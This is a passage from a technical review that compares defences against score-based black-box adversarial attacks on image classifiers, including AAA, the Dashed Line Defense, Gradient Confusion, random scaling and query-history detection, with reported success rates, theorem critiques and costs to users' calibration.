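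| Adversarial training | 22.5% | 22.9% |
| AAA, linear | 15.0% | 19.0% |

AAA did best, and accuracy on unaltered images rose by a negligible 0.06 percentage points on both datasets. Its lead over adversarial training is smaller here than in the paper's own figures, which also count images that the adversarially trained model mislabelled before any attack. Unlike AAA, adversarial training also helps against white-box attacks. The two can work together, as they did in one of the paper's CIFAR-10 tests.

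The Square Attack, which follows the returned scores, gained almost nothing against AAA on CIFAR-10 after its first 100 queries. The defended model's accuracy was 81.4% after 100 queries and 80.6% after 2,500.

### When the attacker knew about AAA

Chen and colleagues also tested AAA against two attacks adapted to the defence, but allowed them only 100 queries per image. These attacks reduced the linear version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.4% to as little as 57.3%. The sine version's accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 76.4%, and they concluded that this version also misleads attackers who know about the defence.

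That conclusion did not hold for longer attacks. *Random Logit Scaling* tested the sine version of AAA on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with up to 10,000 queries per image. The ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 45.8% of images, and a version designed for AAA succeeded on 81.4%. The adapted attack's successes took 2,946 queries on average, while the original test had allowed only 100. AAA still greatly increased the number of queries the attack needed.

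Chen and colleagues argue that attackers usually don't know which defence they face, and that finding out takes queries and effort. Their results give this some support, since both modified attacks did worse than the ordinary one against an undefended classifier. But the defence and its code are public, and an attacker who can make several attempts can try more than one attack, so secrecy may delay an attacker but a defender can't count on it.

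### A broken line instead of a slope

Fu and colleagues designed the Dashed Line Defense, published in February 2026, after finding that informed attackers could exploit both versions of AAA. It also divides the margin into intervals of length 6. Each interval has an upper and a lower branch, and the defence switches between them in narrow strips, each 0.12 wide. If b is the bottom of the interval and r = m − b is the distance above it, the returned margin is

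b + 1.8 + 0.7r on the upper branch, and b + 1.8 − 0.3r on the lower branch.

A better image gets a lower margin on the upper branch, as it should, but a higher one on the lower branch. The table compares the margins this defence returns with the targets AAA sets.

| True margin | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
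| 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

When an ordinary search reaches a true margin of 5.0, the returned margin is 0.3. Every better image in the same interval has a higher returned margin, so the search stalls unless a single change takes it out of the interval. AAA has the same effect over long stretches, but in a regular pattern. The Dashed Line Defense's frequent jumps make it hard to tell from a change in the returned margin whether the image has improved.

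Fu and colleagues prove a bound for a random version of the defence, which picks the upper branch with probability p. Suppose the original margin is at least τ and no single proposal changes the margin by as much as s. An ordinary search then succeeds with probability at most

p^k, where k is (τ − s)/s rounded down,

even with unlimited queries. With τ = 6, p = 0.5 and s = 0.5, k is 11 and the bound is 0.05%. The reason is that the search has to pass through at least 11 accepted images without landing on the lower branch once.

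The bound weakens quickly if the attacker can make larger moves. It rises to 25% with s = 2 and to 100% with s = 6, where it provides no guarantee. It also covers only an attacker who follows the usual rule of accepting lower margins. Fu and colleagues recommend the deterministic version in practice, because repeated queries would weaken the random one.

They tested the defence on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries per image. They used the ordinary Square Attack and three versions modified to counter such defences, and chose the settings that most favoured the attacker. Each cell gives the ordinary attack's success rate, followed by the highest rate among the four attacks. For input noise, both figures include images that the classifier mislabelled because of the noise alone.

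| Defence | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4%, 98.4% | 96.9%, 96.9% | 84.9%, 84.9% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 46.7%, 46.9% | 46.2%, 46.2% | 27.0%, 27.0% |
| AAA, sine | 47.6%, 63.2% | 38.3%, 58.5% | 29.5%, 43.7% |
| AAA, linear | 26.6%, 77.8% | 20.1%, 82.5% | 8.1%, 59.4% |
| Dashed Line | 27.7%, 39.1% | 23.6%, 33.7% | 9.0%, 18.6% |

AAA's linear version was the strongest defence against the ordinary attack but the weakest against an attacker who knew about the defence. On RegNet-Y, that knowledge raised the attack success rate from 20.1% to 82.5%. The rate rose much less with the Dashed Line Defense, which also had the lowest attack success rate on all three networks when the attacker could choose the best of the four attacks. Its worst-case rate was also lower than those of AAA and input noise under an ℓ2 budget.

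Fu and colleagues call this outcome a global Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its strategy. Their experiment supports this claim only for the four attacks and the few defences they tried. One attack exploits a known weakness of AAA, but none was as closely tailored to the Dashed Line Defense. All four were variants of the Square Attack, which Fu and colleagues describe as the strongest attack in BlackboxBench, although MCG ranks higher there.

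### Misdirecting the gradient

The Gradient Confusion Defense, which *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* proposed in October 2026, uses the classifier's own gradients to choose the scores it returns. Let f(x) be the true probability margin and f̃(x) the margin that the attacker sees. For each query, the defence looks for a set of probabilities that minimises

⟨∇f(x), ∇f̃(x)⟩,

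the inner product of the two gradients. This is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so it is negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. The returned probabilities may differ from the originals by at most ξ = 0.5 in total, before a final rescaling.

An exact solution would be circular, because the gradient of the returned margin depends on how the defence changes the scores of nearby images. The defence therefore assumes that the returned logits respond to the input in the same way as the original ones. It then proceeds as follows:

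1. Calculate J, the matrix of slopes that describes how each logit responds to each component of the image.
2. Calculate the target direction −JᵀJ∇_z f, where ∇_z f is the gradient of the true margin with respect to the logits.
3. Search for probabilities whose own margin gradient, taken with respect to the logits, lines up with this target. For ImageNet, adjust only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities.
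4. Rescale the result to add up to 1, and restore the original top class if it has changed.

The assumption about the logits is questionable. The limit ξ keeps the returned values close to the originals, but functions with similar values can have very different slopes.

The paper reports untargeted attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, with a limit of 1,000 queries per image. For ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 0.05 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the defence cut the Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%, SignHunter's from 99.0% to 14.5% and the bandit attack's from 98.0% to 28.1%. It also cut the success rate of the sparse attack BruSLeAttack from 79.8% to 38.6%. On ImageNet, the bandit attack's rate fell from 87.1% to 35.7% on ResNet-50, and the Square Attack's fell from 97.9% to 33.8% on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. With AAA instead, the Square Attack's rate on the transformer was lower, at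 26.7%.

### What the gradient theorems prove

The gradient-estimation theorem describes a random mixture in which each query returns the true margin with probability p and the altered margin otherwise. It assumes that both margins change at no more than a fixed rate as the image changes (a Lipschitz condition), and that they differ by at most a small constant on every image. The attacker uses a small sampling width and a particular fixed step size.

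Let A be the average squared length of the true margin's gradient over T steps, and B the average inner product of the true and altered gradients, both for slightly smoothed margins. The theorem states that

p·A + (1 − p)·B ≤ C/√T,

where C depends on the number of dimensions, the perturbation budget and the two rates of change. Dividing by p gives

A ≤ C/(p√T) − B·(1 − p)/p.

A small A means the attacker has come close to a point where the true margin is flat, which the paper treats as success. If the defence makes B negative, the bound on A rises. With p = 0.5 and B = −0.2, for example, the bound never falls below 0.2, however long the attack runs.

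The theorem doesn't prove that the attack slows down, because it only sets an upper bound on A, and a higher upper bound still allows A to be zero. Showing that the attacker needs more queries would require a lower bound on A. Fu and colleagues make the same objection to the theory behind Random Noise Defense.

The actual defence also always returns the altered scores, so p = 0. The term with A then disappears, leaving B ≤ C/√T, which does not constrain the true gradient's length. C also grows with the number of dimensions to the power of 1.5. If the other constants are near 1, an attack on an image with 150,528 components would need about 10¹⁶ steps before C/√T fell to 1.

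A second theorem, about random search, does give a lower bound. It assumes that both margins are smooth and that the attacker tries normally distributed directions. When p = 0 and the steps are very small, the returned scores reverse the sign of a comparison with probability about θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An angle of 50 degrees makes 28% of comparisons wrong, and an angle of 90 degrees makes half of them wrong.

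For larger steps, the theorem subtracts a correction proportional to the step size times the number of dimensions. On ImageNet this correction can easily exceed θ/π, which makes the bound negative. The Square Attack's large, square-shaped changes don't fit the theorem's assumptions well either.

The measured angles don't seem large enough to explain the drop in success rates. For ten ImageNet images, the average angle between the true and returned gradients ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees, with many near 50. All are below 90 degrees, so the average directions still pointed towards a lower true margin. At 50 degrees the cosine is 0.64, far higher than the 0.01 that NES typically achieves without any defence. Sudden changes in the returned probabilities from one image to the next may also be misleading the attacks.

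### Adaptive tests that were not designed for the defence

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* tests two adaptive attacks, each on 1,000 ImageNet images with ViT-B/16. One averages repeated readings of the scores, which can't help against a deterministic defence. The other is the attack designed against AAA in *Random Logit Scaling*. The table shows their success rates.

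| Defence | Averaging attack | Attack designed for AAA |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Random scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| Gradient Confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% |

The paper takes the higher figure in each row as the worst case and ranks Gradient Confusion first. But the ordinary Square Attack had succeeded on 33.8% of images against it, more than either adaptive attack. If that figure is used as the worst case, Gradient Confusion leads random scaling by only 2.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance with 1,000 images.

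An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one has not adapted to the defence, so these results don't show how well Gradient Confusion would hold up against an attacker who knew how it worked. AAA's sine version also looked strong in its first adaptive test but failed in a longer one.

### What users lose

A user may need to know whether the classifier is 60% or 99% sure. A well-calibrated classifier is right on, for example, 80% of the images for which it reports 80% confidence. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after grouping images by confidence.

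The table combines several tests. The accuracy losses and calibration errors are for CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 classifiers. The fourth column gives the average total change in the probabilities for 1,000 ImageNet images, which can be at most 2.

| Defence | Accuracy lost, points | Calibration error | Change in probabilities | Added computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.7% | – | – |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 1 | 3.0% | 0.11 | Negligible |
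| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 4.0% | 0.33 | Negligible |
| AAA, sine | 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.28 | About 14% (linear version) |
| Dashed Line | 0 | Not reported | Not reported | Negligible |
| Gradient Confusion | 0 | Not reported | 0.58 | About 15% |

AAA is the only defence in the table that improved calibration. Calibration is averaged over many images, so AAA can still distort individual scores badly. Its largest change to an ImageNet image's probabilities was 1.60.

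With the wider scaling range of 0.5 to 1,000, the calibration error rises to 4.48%. This nearly equals the 4.47% of images that the classifier mislabels, so the defence appears to report almost 100% confidence whether the label is right or wrong. Such scores are nearly useless for judging when to distrust the classifier.

The two newest defences may also make the scores much less useful to users. Gradient Confusion's average change of 0.58 moves 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others. The Dashed Line Defense can lower a logit margin from 5 to 0.3. If only two classes have appreciable probability, this reduces the reported confidence from 99% to 57%.

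Random scaling, AAA and the Dashed Line Defense need only the classifier's output, so a company could add them to a model it can't inspect. Gradient Confusion also needs the model's gradients. Its reported 15% increase in computing time is surprisingly low, since calculating a network's gradients usually takes at least as long as making a prediction.

### Detecting an attack from its queries

A defender can also look for attacks in the record of past queries, which is called stateful detection. The images in a score-based attack are usually very similar, and ordinary users rarely submit hundreds of near-duplicates. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.05, for example, any two candidate images differ by at most 0.1 in each component, or about 26 brightness levels.

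A detector stores a compact description of each query and compares new queries with earlier ones. If it finds too many close matches, the service can refuse to answer or suspend the account. Unlike the defences above, detection doesn't change the scores that ordinary users receive. But the service has to store and search past queries, and it may wrongly flag a user who submits successive frames of a video.

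Detection and altered scores could reinforce each other. *Random Logit Scaling* notes that forcing an attacker to make more queries also makes the attack easier to detect. Attacks that succeed within a few queries give a detector little evidence, and altered scores also do least to stop them. None of the papers on the four newer defences tests combining altered scores with detection.
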